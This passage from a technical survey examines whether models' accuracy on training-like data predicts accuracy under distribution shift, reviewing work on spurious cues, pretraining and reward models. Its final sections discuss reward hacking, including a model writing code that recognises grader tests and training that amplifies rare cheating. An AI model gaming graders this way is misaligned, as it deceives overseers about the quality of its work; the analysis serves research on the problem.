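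The study also found exceptions. On Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumours in tissue images from several hospitals, models with 95% iid accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on images from a new hospital. Most of this variation remained after averaging each model's results over ten training runs. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images reduced $R^2$ to 0.44, but noise with the same covariance as the images gave 0.93, as expected from the simple model. A different split of the wildlife data also weakened the trend. Miller and colleagues therefore treat the advice to select models by iid accuracy as conditional, and reject the idea that researchers should work only on improving it.

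### Reading the scatter plot

In 2022 Florian Wenzel and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet models on many datasets and, for each dataset, plotted accuracy on iid test data against accuracy on shifted data. They found a clear rising line for only some datasets. Teney and colleagues describe four patterns in those graphs and add a fifth, a falling line, where higher iid accuracy comes with lower shifted accuracy. Wenzel and colleagues had looked for this pattern but never seen it.

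| Pattern | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Rising line | A mild shift, where improving iid accuracy also improves shifted accuracy |
| Vertical line | Underspecification, because models with equal iid accuracy differ on the shifted data |
| Flat line at low shifted accuracy | A shift so severe that little of what the models learned carries over |
| No clear trend | Underspecification in a hard task, where many training runs also end in poor solutions on $P$ |
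| Falling line | A conflict, because the features that raise iid accuracy mislead on the shifted data |

Teney and colleagues expect the patterns to appear roughly in this order as a shift grows, because larger shifts make more features misleading, but they call the ordering informal. The pattern also depends heavily on which models someone plots.

### Photographs that better models get wrong

In *Deconstructing Distributions*, Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) took networks at different stages of training and plotted how often they classified a given image correctly against their overall accuracy. For many images the two rose together, but for some the more accurate networks did worse. In a photograph of a Dalmatian with a football, for example, only the more accurate networks recognised the ball, which drew them away from the label "Dalmatian".

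Kaplun and colleagues built a test set of such images, called CIFAR-10-Neg. They trained several ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, then scored each CINIC-10 test image by adding up the drops in accuracy on that image as overall accuracy rose. Mislabelled images could also score highly, because better models are more likely to contradict a wrong label. The researchers therefore discarded every image that a fine-tuned CLIP model, which had learned from captioned images, classified differently from its label. They then kept the 100 highest-scoring images in each class. On these 1,000 images, accuracy fell by nearly 20 points as CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 60% to 80%.

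DenseNet-121 networks, which have a different design and were not used in the selection, showed the same drop. Networks pretrained on ImageNet improved on both sets.

Miller and colleagues also found an almost perfect rising line on CINIC-10. Its test set has 90,000 images, so accuracy can rise on the whole set while falling steeply on about 1% of it. But Kaplun and colleagues also found images with this inverse trend in CIFAR-10's own test set, where nothing has shifted and gains on other images outweigh the losses. An inverse trend on selected images therefore does not by itself show that a spurious association has changed. The experiment also provides little evidence about near-optimal predictors, because 80% is well below the best accuracy on CIFAR-10.

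### Tissue images from a new hospital

Teney and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had plotted too narrow a range of models. They returned to Camelyon17 with ten DenseNet-121 networks that differed only in their pretraining seed. They retrained only the last layer of each network, using ten seeds and one to ten epochs (passes through the training data), which produced 1,000 classifiers. Among classifiers built on the same network, the retraining seed made little difference, but as the number of epochs varied, accuracy at the new hospital usually fell as iid accuracy rose. The range of iid accuracy was narrow, however.

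To cover a wider range, the researchers also trained classifiers in groups of 24 with a diversity loss added to the usual one:

$$L=L_{\text{classification}}+\lambda\sum_{x}\sum_{i<j}\nabla g_i(h)\cdot\nabla g_j(h)$$

Here $h$ is the vector of features that the frozen network computes from image $x$, and $\nabla g_i(h)$ measures how classifier $i$'s output responds to each feature. The second term is large when two classifiers respond to the same features, so minimising it pushes them to use different ones. In the resulting graphs, accuracy at the new hospital first rises and then falls as iid accuracy increases.

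The trade-off disappeared from the graph when Teney and colleagues plotted only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten epochs, with all ten networks together. The points formed a vertical line like the one in Wenzel and colleagues' work. Fixing the number of epochs had removed the variation that produced the falling lines. The remaining variation came from differences between the pretrained networks, which had similar iid accuracy but widely varying accuracy at the new hospital. Anyone who saw only this graph would have diagnosed underspecification and missed the trade-off.

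Selecting models by iid accuracy has a similar effect. Teney and colleagues criticise Spawrious, a 2023 benchmark paper that tuned every method for iid accuracy, reached 98% to 99% with all of them, and reported no correlation between iid and shifted accuracy. With so little variation in iid accuracy, a correlation would have been very hard to detect.

However, Teney and colleagues note that other methods, which build in more knowledge of the task, exceed both the highest iid accuracy and the highest shifted accuracy in their experiments. The falling lines on Camelyon17 show a trade-off among last layers trained on these frozen networks, but they don't establish a structural failure, because a larger model class contains predictors that avoid the trade-off.

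Teney and colleagues tested five more datasets, using ordinary training and several standard adjustments such as balancing the classes. They ran each method with ten seeds and plotted the results from every epoch.

| Dataset | Task | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| WildTime-arXiv | Assign abstracts from another period to 172 subject categories | Clear trade-off |
| Waterbirds | Tell land birds from waterbirds when the link with the background reverses | Clear trade-off |
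| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments in the worst-off group | Pronounced after fine-tuning, minimal when only the last layer was trained |
| WildTime-Yearbook | Classify portraits from another period as male or female | Mostly rising, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models |
| WildTime-MIMIC-Readmission | Predict whether patients from another period return to hospital | Mostly rising |

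They count four of the five as showing an inverse pattern to some extent, but only the first two show it clearly throughout, and Waterbirds is a synthetic dataset made to contain a reversal. The graphs also mark the epoch with the best iid accuracy and the epoch with the best shifted accuracy in each run. The full set of points is better evidence than these pairs, which would suggest a trade-off even if both accuracies fluctuated at random. Each epoch was chosen for having the best accuracy on one of the two measures, so it can't score lower than the other epoch on that measure.

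### Which shifts can reveal a spurious association?

The next argument was about the test data. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and proves that accuracy on the line disappears when they hold. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), describes such a condition in words: the spurious association must reverse in the shifted data, or its signal must become weak enough relative to the noise.

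The cow example shows why a weaker association is not enough. One animal in five faces away from the camera. Suppose models differ only in how often they use the background to classify these animals instead of guessing. A model that always guesses has 90% iid accuracy, and one that always uses the background has 98%. Their accuracy on shifted data depends on how many animals in that data stand on their usual ground.

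| Animals on usual ground | Background never used | Background used for animals facing away | Change in shifted accuracy per extra point of iid accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (as in training) | 90% | 98% | +1 |
| 70% | 90% | 94% | +0.5 |
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| 30% | 90% | 86% | −0.5 |
| 10% | 90% | 82% | −1 |

When 70% of the animals stand on their usual ground, the association has weakened a lot, but using it still improves accuracy on average. A benchmark with this shift would show accuracy on the line, and the model that uses the background would rank first. The slope of deployment accuracy against test accuracy turns negative only when fewer than half of the animals stand on their usual ground.

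In the regression example too, using the spurious feature did harm only once its noise had grown past a threshold.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues call a benchmark misspecified if its shift doesn't harm models that use spurious features. (Teney and colleagues use "misspecification" for the opposite case, where higher test accuracy comes with lower deployment accuracy.) They examined datasets from two widely used collections, DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most show accuracy on the line. That may help explain why ordinary training did as well on DomainBed as methods designed for shifted data, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reported in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend benchmarks without accuracy on the line and warn against averaging results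 across datasets. They suggest looking for events that change an association naturally, such as a pandemic.

The result gives a good reason to distrust a rising line as evidence that models ignore spurious features, but it doesn't show that every benchmark without a rising line is a good test of whether they do. On CIFAR-10, for instance, random noise weakened the trend without reversing any particular association. Stanford HAI claims more than the proof supports when it describes benchmarks without accuracy on the line as reliable tests.

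Whether a benchmark should be called "misspecified" also depends on its purpose. If its shift resembles the one users will meet, a positive correlation between test accuracy and accuracy on the shifted data suggests that models with higher test accuracy will also have higher average accuracy in deployment, whatever features they use. The correlation is misleading if it is taken as a guarantee about a different shift or about every group within the same data.

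### OODSelect

Even when the line rises overall, it can fall for some of the images. In the benchmark where 70% of the animals stand on their usual ground, using the background raises accuracy on those animals from 90% to 100% but lowers it on the others from 90% to 80%. Someone who had recorded the backgrounds could separate the two groups. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, wanted to find such groups without any record of this kind. Their method, OODSelect, works as follows:

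1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same data and measure each one's iid accuracy.
2. Record, for every model and every shifted example, whether the model classified the example correctly.
3. Choose a subset size $S$ and search for the $S$ examples on which accuracy has the lowest correlation with iid accuracy across models.
4. Measure the correlation on that subset again, using models that took no part in the search.

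There are far too many possible subsets to try them all. The search therefore gives each of the $d$ examples a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to minimise

$$\operatorname{corr}(a_P,a_s)+\lambda\Big(S-\sum_{j=1}^{d}s_j\Big)^2$$

where $a_P$ lists the models' iid accuracies on the probit scale and $a_s$ lists their accuracies on the weighted examples. The second term keeps the subset close to the chosen size. Without it, the search could settle on a handful of examples.

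The table shows the largest subset that Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues report with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Shifted data | Examples | Largest inverse subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, photographs from another collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
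| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita, a new wildlife camera | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS, sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the X-rays, 1,800 models were trained on data from four other collections to distinguish images with a medical finding from those without. The correlation between accuracy on iid images and accuracy on shifted images was 0.86 across all 71,433 shifted images, but −0.60 on the selected 55,000. For the wildlife camera, the correlation was 0.89 overall and −0.77 on 1,000 selected images. The selected images included half-hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the rejected ones looked more like the training data, with animals centred in the frame in daylight.

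The result for PACS was much weaker. For models trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons, the correlation on sketches was 0.81. It fell to only −0.33 on a subset of about 8% of the sketches, and was close to zero on a subset of 60%. *OoD Bench* (2022) offers a possible reason by distinguishing shifts that bring new kinds of input, as in PACS, from shifts in a spurious correlation, as in Colored MNIST. A drawing style absent from training may make all the models worse without making any particular cue misleading. But this can't be the whole explanation, because *OoD Bench* puts VLCS in the same group as PACS, and OODSelect found an inverse subset covering 30% of VLCS.

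Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also use "accuracy on the line" more loosely than Miller and colleagues did. They apply it to any correlation above 0.3, which corresponds to an $R^2$ of 0.09. The overall correlation of 0.86 for X-rays corresponds to an $R^2$ of 0.74, well below the 0.99 that made the original lines striking. The inverse correlation of −0.60 corresponds to 0.36, so iid accuracy accounts for only about a third of the variation between models on those 55,000 images.

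### Does the selection explain the result?

OODSelect looks for inverse trends, so it is no surprise that it finds them. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues therefore ran several checks. The correlation stayed strongly positive in random subsets and in most subsets of the images that differed most from the training data, as measured by CLIP. It was near zero on the images that models most often misclassified, which suggests that the search does more than collect hard cases. Rank correlations, which reduce the influence of outliers, gave similar results.

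The best check used different designs for the search and the final test, for example ResNets for one and vision transformers for the other. The inverse trend became weaker but did not disappear. Subsets of different sizes also overlapped more than chance would predict. Together these results make it unlikely that the search merely fitted random quirks of particular models. (Vision-language models that had no training on these tasks mostly showed strong positive correlations on the same subsets. The researchers don't treat this as robustness, because for such models both sets of images may be equally new or equally familiar.)

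However, the final test used new models on the same images. It shows that models of this sort tend to behave alike on those 55,000 X-rays, but it doesn't show that the next 55,000 patients will include a similar group. To test that, researchers would need to define the group in advance with a rule, such as "infrared images with the animal partly hidden", and apply it to new images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tried to generate such descriptions with language and vision models, but the results were inconsistent.

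The researchers had medical records for the X-rays, which should make the subset easier to describe. The share of images without a finding was nearly the same in the subset (39%) as in the full set (38%). The label "Pleural Other", for less common conditions of the lining around the lungs, was more frequent in the subset (68%) than in the full set (61%). The researchers take this as a sign that better models did worse on patients with these conditions. But a group can be more common in the subset without showing an inverse trend itself, so they would need to plot accuracy for those patients alone. The percentages are also puzzling, because if 39% of the subset has no finding, at most 61% can have one. A 68% share for a single label makes sense only if the study doesn't count it as a finding.

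Wrong labels are another possible cause. A better model is more likely to classify a wrongly labelled X-ray correctly, which the test counts as an error, so a search for inverse trends would tend to collect such images. The check on the most misclassified images doesn't exclude this, because wrong labels may be only a small part of that set. Kaplun and colleagues filtered their images for this reason. Running OODSelect on held-out data from $P$ would also help, because any inverse subset found there would have arisen without a shift.

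The size of a subset also doesn't show how many patients are worse off, because correlation measures how consistently two quantities move together, not how far they move. Suppose that every model gives the same answers on 50,000 X-rays, and that on another 5,000, accuracy falls by one point for each point of iid accuracy gained. Across all 55,000 images, the inverse correlation is perfect on the ordinary accuracy scale, but accuracy falls by only 0.09 points per point gained, and all of the fall comes from 9% of the images. The slope and the difference in accuracy between the best and worst models would therefore both be more informative than the correlation.

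The paper's wording also became more cautious. In the preprint, the positive correlation is "often an artifact" of pooling different examples, but in the conference abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues write that it "can be" one. The softer version fits the evidence better. OODSelect shows that a good average can hide groups of images on which better models do worse, but it doesn't identify the cause or show how many people are affected.

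### What a correlation across models leaves open

The models in these graphs differ in many ways at once. A model with higher iid accuracy may recognise shapes better and also rely more on backgrounds. If the first effect is larger, the line rises even though the spurious association does harm. A falling line can come from a conflict in the data, from training for too long, or from memorising wrong labels, as in the experiments of Sanyal and colleagues. To separate these causes, researchers have to retrain with only one thing changed, as in the kidney experiment.

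The direction of a line also doesn't show whether a failure is structural, because it doesn't measure how much iid accuracy a model must lose to do better in deployment. A line through models with 60% to 90% accuracy may not describe the few most accurate ones well, and in the Yearbook data a small trade-off appeared only among those. A steep falling line could span only half a percentage point of iid accuracy, which many users would give up for better accuracy in deployment.

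We also can't turn the counts into a rate. The datasets in these studies are benchmarks that researchers chose to build and share, often because they expected models to struggle on them. The pools of models are just as arbitrary, and training another thousand variants of one design could change a correlation without any change in the data. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that the frequency of inverse trends is hard to estimate. An estimate would need a representative sample of deployments, a requirement that users had stated in advance for each one, and a measurement of the iid accuracy lost by meeting that requirement.

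## Do large pretrained models and language models escape the conflict?

Many of the models in these comparisons learned from a single labelled dataset. Developers now usually start with a model pretrained on a large and varied collection, often taken from the web, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller dataset for the task. Pretraining could ease the conflict in two ways. A varied collection includes cows on beaches, so fewer associations hold throughout it. Pretraining may also teach stable features that a small dataset could not, such as how a cow looks from behind, so the model gains less from using the background.

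### What fine-tuning keeps and what it overwrites

The fine-tuning data may still be biased, and pretraining helps much less with that. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, prove a result for logistic regression trained by gradient descent. Suppose the fine-tuning inputs vary only within some subspace $W$ of all possible inputs, and the loss has a minimum. The final weights are then

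$$\hat w = w^*_{W} + \text{proj}_{W^\perp}\, w_{\text{init}}$$

The first term depends only on the fine-tuning data. The second is the part of the pretrained weights that lies along directions in which that data never varies.

In the stars and moons example, suppose shape and position are coded as $\pm1$ and always agree in the fine-tuning data, with a few wrong labels so that the loss has a minimum. Each fine-tuning step then changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them keeps its pretrained value. When shape and position disagree in deployment, the answer depends on that difference, so a model that began fine-tuning with more weight on shape will classify by shape.

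In Colored MNIST, by contrast, shape and colour disagree in 32.5% of the training images, so the data determine both weights. The weights converge to $\ln(0.75/0.25)=1.10$ for shape and $\ln(0.85/0.15)=1.73$ for colour from any starting point. In this simple setting, pretraining can resolve underspecification but cannot remove a structural conflict from the fine-tuning data. The theorem is only a guide for large networks, because they also learn new features and their training often stops before reaching a minimum.

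Experiments with image classifiers fit this account well. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured how much more accurate pretrained models were on shifted data than the trend among models trained from scratch would predict from their accuracy on unshifted data. Among 55 pretrained models fine-tuned on ImageNet, the largest gain was 1.8 points on the test set that Recht and colleagues made by repeating ImageNet's collection process, but some models gained a lot on sketches. The researchers also created shifts of their own. Pretraining gave almost no advantage when a tint predicted the label in the training images but not in the test images. It helped substantially when the test images had tints absent from training or were upside down. In a hair-colour classification task, fine-tuning on just 64 examples chosen to remove the bias gave a more robust model than fine-tuning on the whole CelebA dataset.

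### Larger datasets and larger models

Collecting more data from the same source doesn't remove a bias, because the larger sample contains the same association. More data helps when it adds sources with different associations, or enough exceptions for a model to learn from.

A related limit applies to facts that people rarely write down. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION-2B, a web collection of two billion images, express a spatial relation such as "left of", compared with 3.2% that contain the word "black". People seldom mention spatial relations without a reason to, and collecting more captions does not change that habit. Larger models and datasets did not make models competent at spatial relations, counting, negation or time, but asking annotators for this information helped. The problem here is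 missing information rather than a spurious association, but in both cases the source of the data matters more than the amount.

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on spurious associations themselves. It tests 194 public models that match images to text, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, without fine-tuning them, on datasets including CelebA and UrbanCars. In CelebA the only spurious cue is gender, while in UrbanCars both the background and a nearby object are spurious cues for the type of car. Accuracy on UrbanCars is for the worst of eight groups.

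| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Rank correlation with amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Average change when only model size grows | +2.6 points | −0.6 points | −4.2 points |

Increasing model size seems to have an inconsistent effect here, although the last figure makes it look harmful. The 26 comparisons behind that figure include 12 rises and 13 falls. In one family, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 34.4% as the models grew, then rose to 50.4% as they grew further.

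Sarridis and colleagues also report that models trained on one curated dataset averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, while models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size averaged 54.1%. They attribute the gap to curation alone, but the two averages cover different kinds of model. Their results also include filtered and unfiltered versions of another collection, each with a billion images. Both versions averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars, but on CelebA the filtered version reached 81.1%, against 52.7% for the unfiltered one. Whether filtering helps may therefore depend on the filter and the cue.

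### Which test is the iid test?

Two of these models had almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 83.1% and 83.0%, but scored 86.4% and 31.2% on UrbanCars. Neither had trained on ImageNet, so it was not an iid test for them, but the result otherwise looks like underspecification.

For a model trained on much of the web and then fine-tuned, "iid" data can mean at least two things: held-out text or images from the pretraining collection, or held-out examples from the fine-tuning data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the second meaning. Many studies instead report accuracy on ordinary benchmark questions, which may match neither. A fine-tuned model that does not rely on a spurious cue might lose accuracy on biased fine-tuning data and still predict web text as well as before, so anyone claiming a structural failure has to specify the distribution $P$.

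Performance on the pretraining distribution is usually measured by log loss on the next token (a word or piece of a word). In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared five seeds of each of five small Pythia language models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters. They measured how much the predicted probabilities differed between seeds on 4,662 tokens of held-out text. The predictions became more alike until about step 256, while the models learned how common each word is, then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, as the models began to use context. After that, predictions from different seeds of the larger models slowly became more alike again, but those of the smallest never did, and the loss fell throughout training. Predictions differed most for rare words and for content words, such as nouns and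 verbs.

Equal loss can hide such differences. If two models each have a log loss within $\varepsilon$ nats of the best possible, Pinsker's inequality limits the average total variation distance between their predictions to $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. For $\varepsilon=0.02$ the limit is 0.2, so the models could assign a fifth of their probability differently on average, and much more in rare contexts. The calculation gives no limit for text unlike the pretraining data. The Pythia comparison measures only disagreement, so it doesn't show which seeds produce the behaviour users need.

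### Spurious cues in everyday photographs

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for spurious cues that vision-language models had picked up without task-specific training. They started with 11,225 multiple-choice questions about images that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. They used GPT-4o and then human reviewers to select the errors that a spurious cue seemed to explain, such as an umbrella suggesting rain on a sunny day. For each selected error, they generated ten images with the cue and ten without. They kept the 124 cues for which at least one of three models was 30 or more points less accurate when the cue was present.

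All 15 models tested, which date from 2025 or earlier, scored below chance on the original 124 questions. The best reached 37.9%, while random guessing would give 40.7%. On randomly drawn questions from the same sources, the models scored between 64% and 85%. GPT-4o's low score (15.3%) follows from how the questions were selected, but the other models' scores suggest that they share many of its errors.

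The researchers then fine-tuned two of the models on some of the cues and tested them on others. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Fine-tuning data | Original questions, unseen cues | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Original questions | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated images with misleading cues | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated images and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% |

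With generated images alone, the model gained 43 points on questions with misleading cues and lost 14 on the others. Its overall accuracy would improve only if more than about 24% of questions had misleading cues. Llama-3.2-11B showed the same pattern, rising from 41.6% to 80.0% on the first kind of question and falling from 73.4% to 56.8% on the second.

Yang and colleagues take the loss as a sign that models rely on shortcuts for their ordinary performance. They may be partly right, but the loss doesn't establish a structural conflict. In the generated images, the most obvious cue always pointed to a wrong answer, so a model could learn to distrust obvious answers in general, which would be another shortcut. Fine-tuning on the original questions gained 10 points with no loss, although the test covered only about 25 cues. In a separate experiment, telling Qwen to watch for spurious features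 raised its accuracy from 37.9% to 51.6% on the original questions and from 70.2% to 72.2% on ordinary questions. At least part of the failure could therefore be avoided without losing accuracy on ordinary questions.

### Sentence structure as a cue to the subject

Cues in text are harder to see. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models link a pattern of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, noun, to a subject area. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 statements of fact, giving each type of fact its own sentence pattern. The instruction-tuned models completed 92% to 94% of the facts correctly with the familiar pattern, but only 40% to 51% with a pattern from another subject. The largest model had the largest drop. Replacing key words with their opposites while keeping the pattern made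 little difference, but filling the pattern with random words reduced accuracy to between 13% and 24%, so the pattern alone was not enough.

Each type of fact had only one pattern, so this experiment lacked positivity, and the held-out examples could not separate pattern from subject. The design also made the pattern unusually useful, because the sentences were deliberately neutral, along the lines of "X is associated with Y". If Paris can be associated with both a country and a continent, the pattern may be the only clue to which answer is expected. Some of the drop might then reflect ambiguous questions rather than mistakes.

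The results on existing data were mixed. When Shaib and colleagues used patterns from another task with synonyms in place of key words, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy at judging the sentiment of tweets fell from 85% to 48%, while Llama-4-Maverick's stayed at 33%. At judging whether one sentence follows from another, OLMo-2-7B fell from 61% to 46% and Llama-4-Maverick from 84% to 81%.

### Success on one shifted test

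In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) examined whether a language model that handles one shift well also handles others. They fine-tuned OPT and OLMo-2 models, with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters, to judge how two sentences are logically related. They trained on one of two datasets and tested on seven others at many points during training.

Models that do well on the training task tend to do well elsewhere, which would create a correlation between any two shifted tests. The researchers therefore predicted each shifted score from the iid score at the same point and kept the residual:

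$$e_t^{d} = s_t^{d} - f^{d}(s_t^{\text{iid}})$$

Here $s_t^d$ is the accuracy on test $d$ at point $t$. The residuals were positively correlated for some pairs of tests and negatively correlated for others, and the sign for a given pair could change from one model to another. The pattern was no clearer in larger models.

Some of this inconsistency could be noise, because several models stayed near chance on some tests. But the average scores also differ widely. OPT-30B, trained on one dataset, scored 86.0% on a similar dataset and 49.7% on a test of paraphrases, where chance is 50%. A developer who had checked only the similar dataset would have missed the failure on paraphrases.

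### Reward models

Reward models are a particularly important case, because their errors can spread to other models. A reward model gives a score $r(x,y)$ to an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Developers train it on pairs of answers that people or other models have compared, usually with the assumption that

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

A reward model's iid accuracy is the share of held-out pairs of answers that it ranks as the raters did. In deployment, developers use its scores either to pick the best of several answers or to train a language model to produce answers that score well. Both uses favour answers that the reward model scores too highly, so it partly determines its own deployment distribution.

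In the common form of this training, a penalty keeps the language model near its starting point $\pi_0$. The ideal result is

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where a smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. If the reward model gives every answer in list form an undeserved bonus $b$, training multiplies the odds of a list by $e^{b/\beta}$, other things being equal. A bonus of $2.4\beta$ is enough to raise the share of lists from 8% to 50%.

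Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) wrote *Helping or Herding?*, an early study that used D'Amour and colleagues' idea of underspecification. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models by combining five pretraining seeds with five fine-tuning seeds. Held-out accuracy varied little, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 1.2 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 answers, they chose differently more than half the time on two of the three tasks.

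Averaging the scores of several reward models reduced the problem. When reward models of the largest size were used to pick the best of 64 summaries, a separate reward model scored the pick above the original language model's output 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared a pretraining seed, and 90% with five that had different seeds. Averaging could not correct errors that the reward models shared. After the language model was trained on assistant conversations, about half its answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length in one task and no longer included numbers in another.

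The lists and the long summaries may have different causes. In the preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, so the format alone did not help predict the raters' choices. A reward model probably did not need to favour lists to be accurate on held-out data, and the share of lists rose to about half with only three of the five reward models. Preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones, so a reward model could gain some accuracy by using length. Only the long summaries look like a possible structural conflict, and a small one.

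Surface cues remain common in the data for testing reward models. *UNMASK* (2026) searched for features that predict labels and found length and formatting cues in parts of the RewardBench2 benchmark. In the benchmark's safety questions, an apologetic refusal raised the odds of one label by a factor of 161. This cue may not be spurious, since refusing may be the right answer to those questions, and the search did not test whether any reward model used it. In the subset on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate features passed the search's criteria.

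### Judging images without looking at them

The clearest measurement of a shortcut in reward models comes from models that judge answers to questions about images. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model from InternVL2-8B on each of three preference datasets and tested each model on all three. Average accuracy was 91.4% on held-out pairs from the dataset a model was trained on and 68.1% on pairs from the other two.

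The researchers then removed the images from both training and testing. Held-out accuracy fell by only 1.2 points on average, so text alone was nearly enough to predict the preferences. In one dataset, the creators had made the rejected answers by inserting false details into correct ones. These details often had little to do with the question, so a reward model could spot them without checking the picture. The model trained on this dataset was right on 100% of held-out pairs but only 47.8% of pairs from one of the other datasets. Answer length was part of the shortcut, but text-only models stayed accurate after the researchers balanced the lengths.

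Their remedy trains a text-only model alongside the main one and gives each example the weight

$$\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{main}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}}$$

where the terms are the two models' losses on that example. If the text-only loss is 0.1 and the main loss 0.7, the weight is 0.125. If the losses are the other way round, it is 0.875. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that text alone does not settle. Average accuracy on the other datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, and held-out accuracy fell from 91.4% to 90.2%.

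If users need 78% on the other datasets, reaching it lowers iid performance by at most about 1.2 points, averaged over the three training sets. The original failure was therefore not structural if we tolerate a loss of two points. We don't know how much iid performance would fall if users needed 90%, or whether 90% is possible, because the datasets also differ in how their makers judged the answers.

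The remedy also improved the choice of answers. On MM-Vet, a general test of vision-language models, InternVL2-8B scored 43.4 without selection. When the ordinary reward model trained on one of the datasets chose the best of 64 answers, the score fell to 39.9. With the remedy, the score was 44.5.

### Removing one bias at a time

According to newer work, correcting one shortcut can strengthen another. *DynaCF* (2026) lists length, formatting and expressed confidence among the cues that reward models use, and notes that training a language model against such reward models can amplify these biases. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates features meant to reflect quality from the rest, which made reward scores less sensitive to length.

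Reducing sensitivity to one cue is not enough, according to *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026). They trained Llama-3.2-3B with a reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token in the answer. At the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. The same training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes. It is less certain that overconfidence caused the loss of accuracy, since shorter answers might reduce accuracy directly.

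Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can certify such a correction. They construct four cases that have the same reward model, correction and test answers, and therefore the same test scores, but start from different language models. After training, the correction succeeds in the first case, succeeds but shifts some of the bias in the second, shifts bias without any benefit in the third, and removes too much in the fourth. Knowing the true quality of every test answer would not help, because the starting model determines which other answers training will reach. Testers can tell the cases apart by measuring true quality and the other biases on answers from the trained models. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections, and none came with all of this evidence.

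### Graders that pay for cheating

A simpler flaw in some graders is that they give high scores for cheating. For example, if a program grades code by running a few tests, a language model may be able to pass by writing code that recognises the tests. Eisenstein and colleagues and Lamparth and colleagues both compare reward-model failures with underspecification, but neither comparison establishes whether a flawed grader creates a structural conflict. We can extend the set definition to this case by replacing accuracy on $P$ with the average score from the grader.

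If honest code can pass every test, honest and cheating models can earn equal scores, and the failure is underspecification. If 5% of the tasks have faulty tests that only cheating can pass, a model that never cheats scores at least 5 points less than one that cheats on those tasks. The failure is then structural if the tolerance is below 5 points. Unlike in the cow example, this conflict can arise without any change in deployment, because the scores are already wrong in training.

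Even rare cheating can then spread quickly. If honest attempts at a task score 0, cheating scores 1, and the starting model cheats in 1% of its attempts, the formula for the ideal result of training gives cheating in 60% of attempts at $\beta=0.2$ and over 99% at $\beta=0.1$.

How often a finished model cheats therefore doesn't show why it cheats. Cheating may have been the only way to get the best score from the grader, or training may have found a cheat even though an honest solution would have scored just as well. To find out, developers could repair the grader, train a new model with it, and score that model with the old grader. If the new model matched the old one's score without cheating, then cheating was not necessary to reach that score.

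## When is the behaviour wanted in deployment unattainable?

In a structural failure, a model can behave as required, but only with lower iid accuracy. Researchers use phrases such as "fundamental trade-off" for this, but also for stronger claims. One is that no predictor could behave as required with the available input. Another is that such a predictor exists but can't be identified from the training data.

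### Three claims about the same digits
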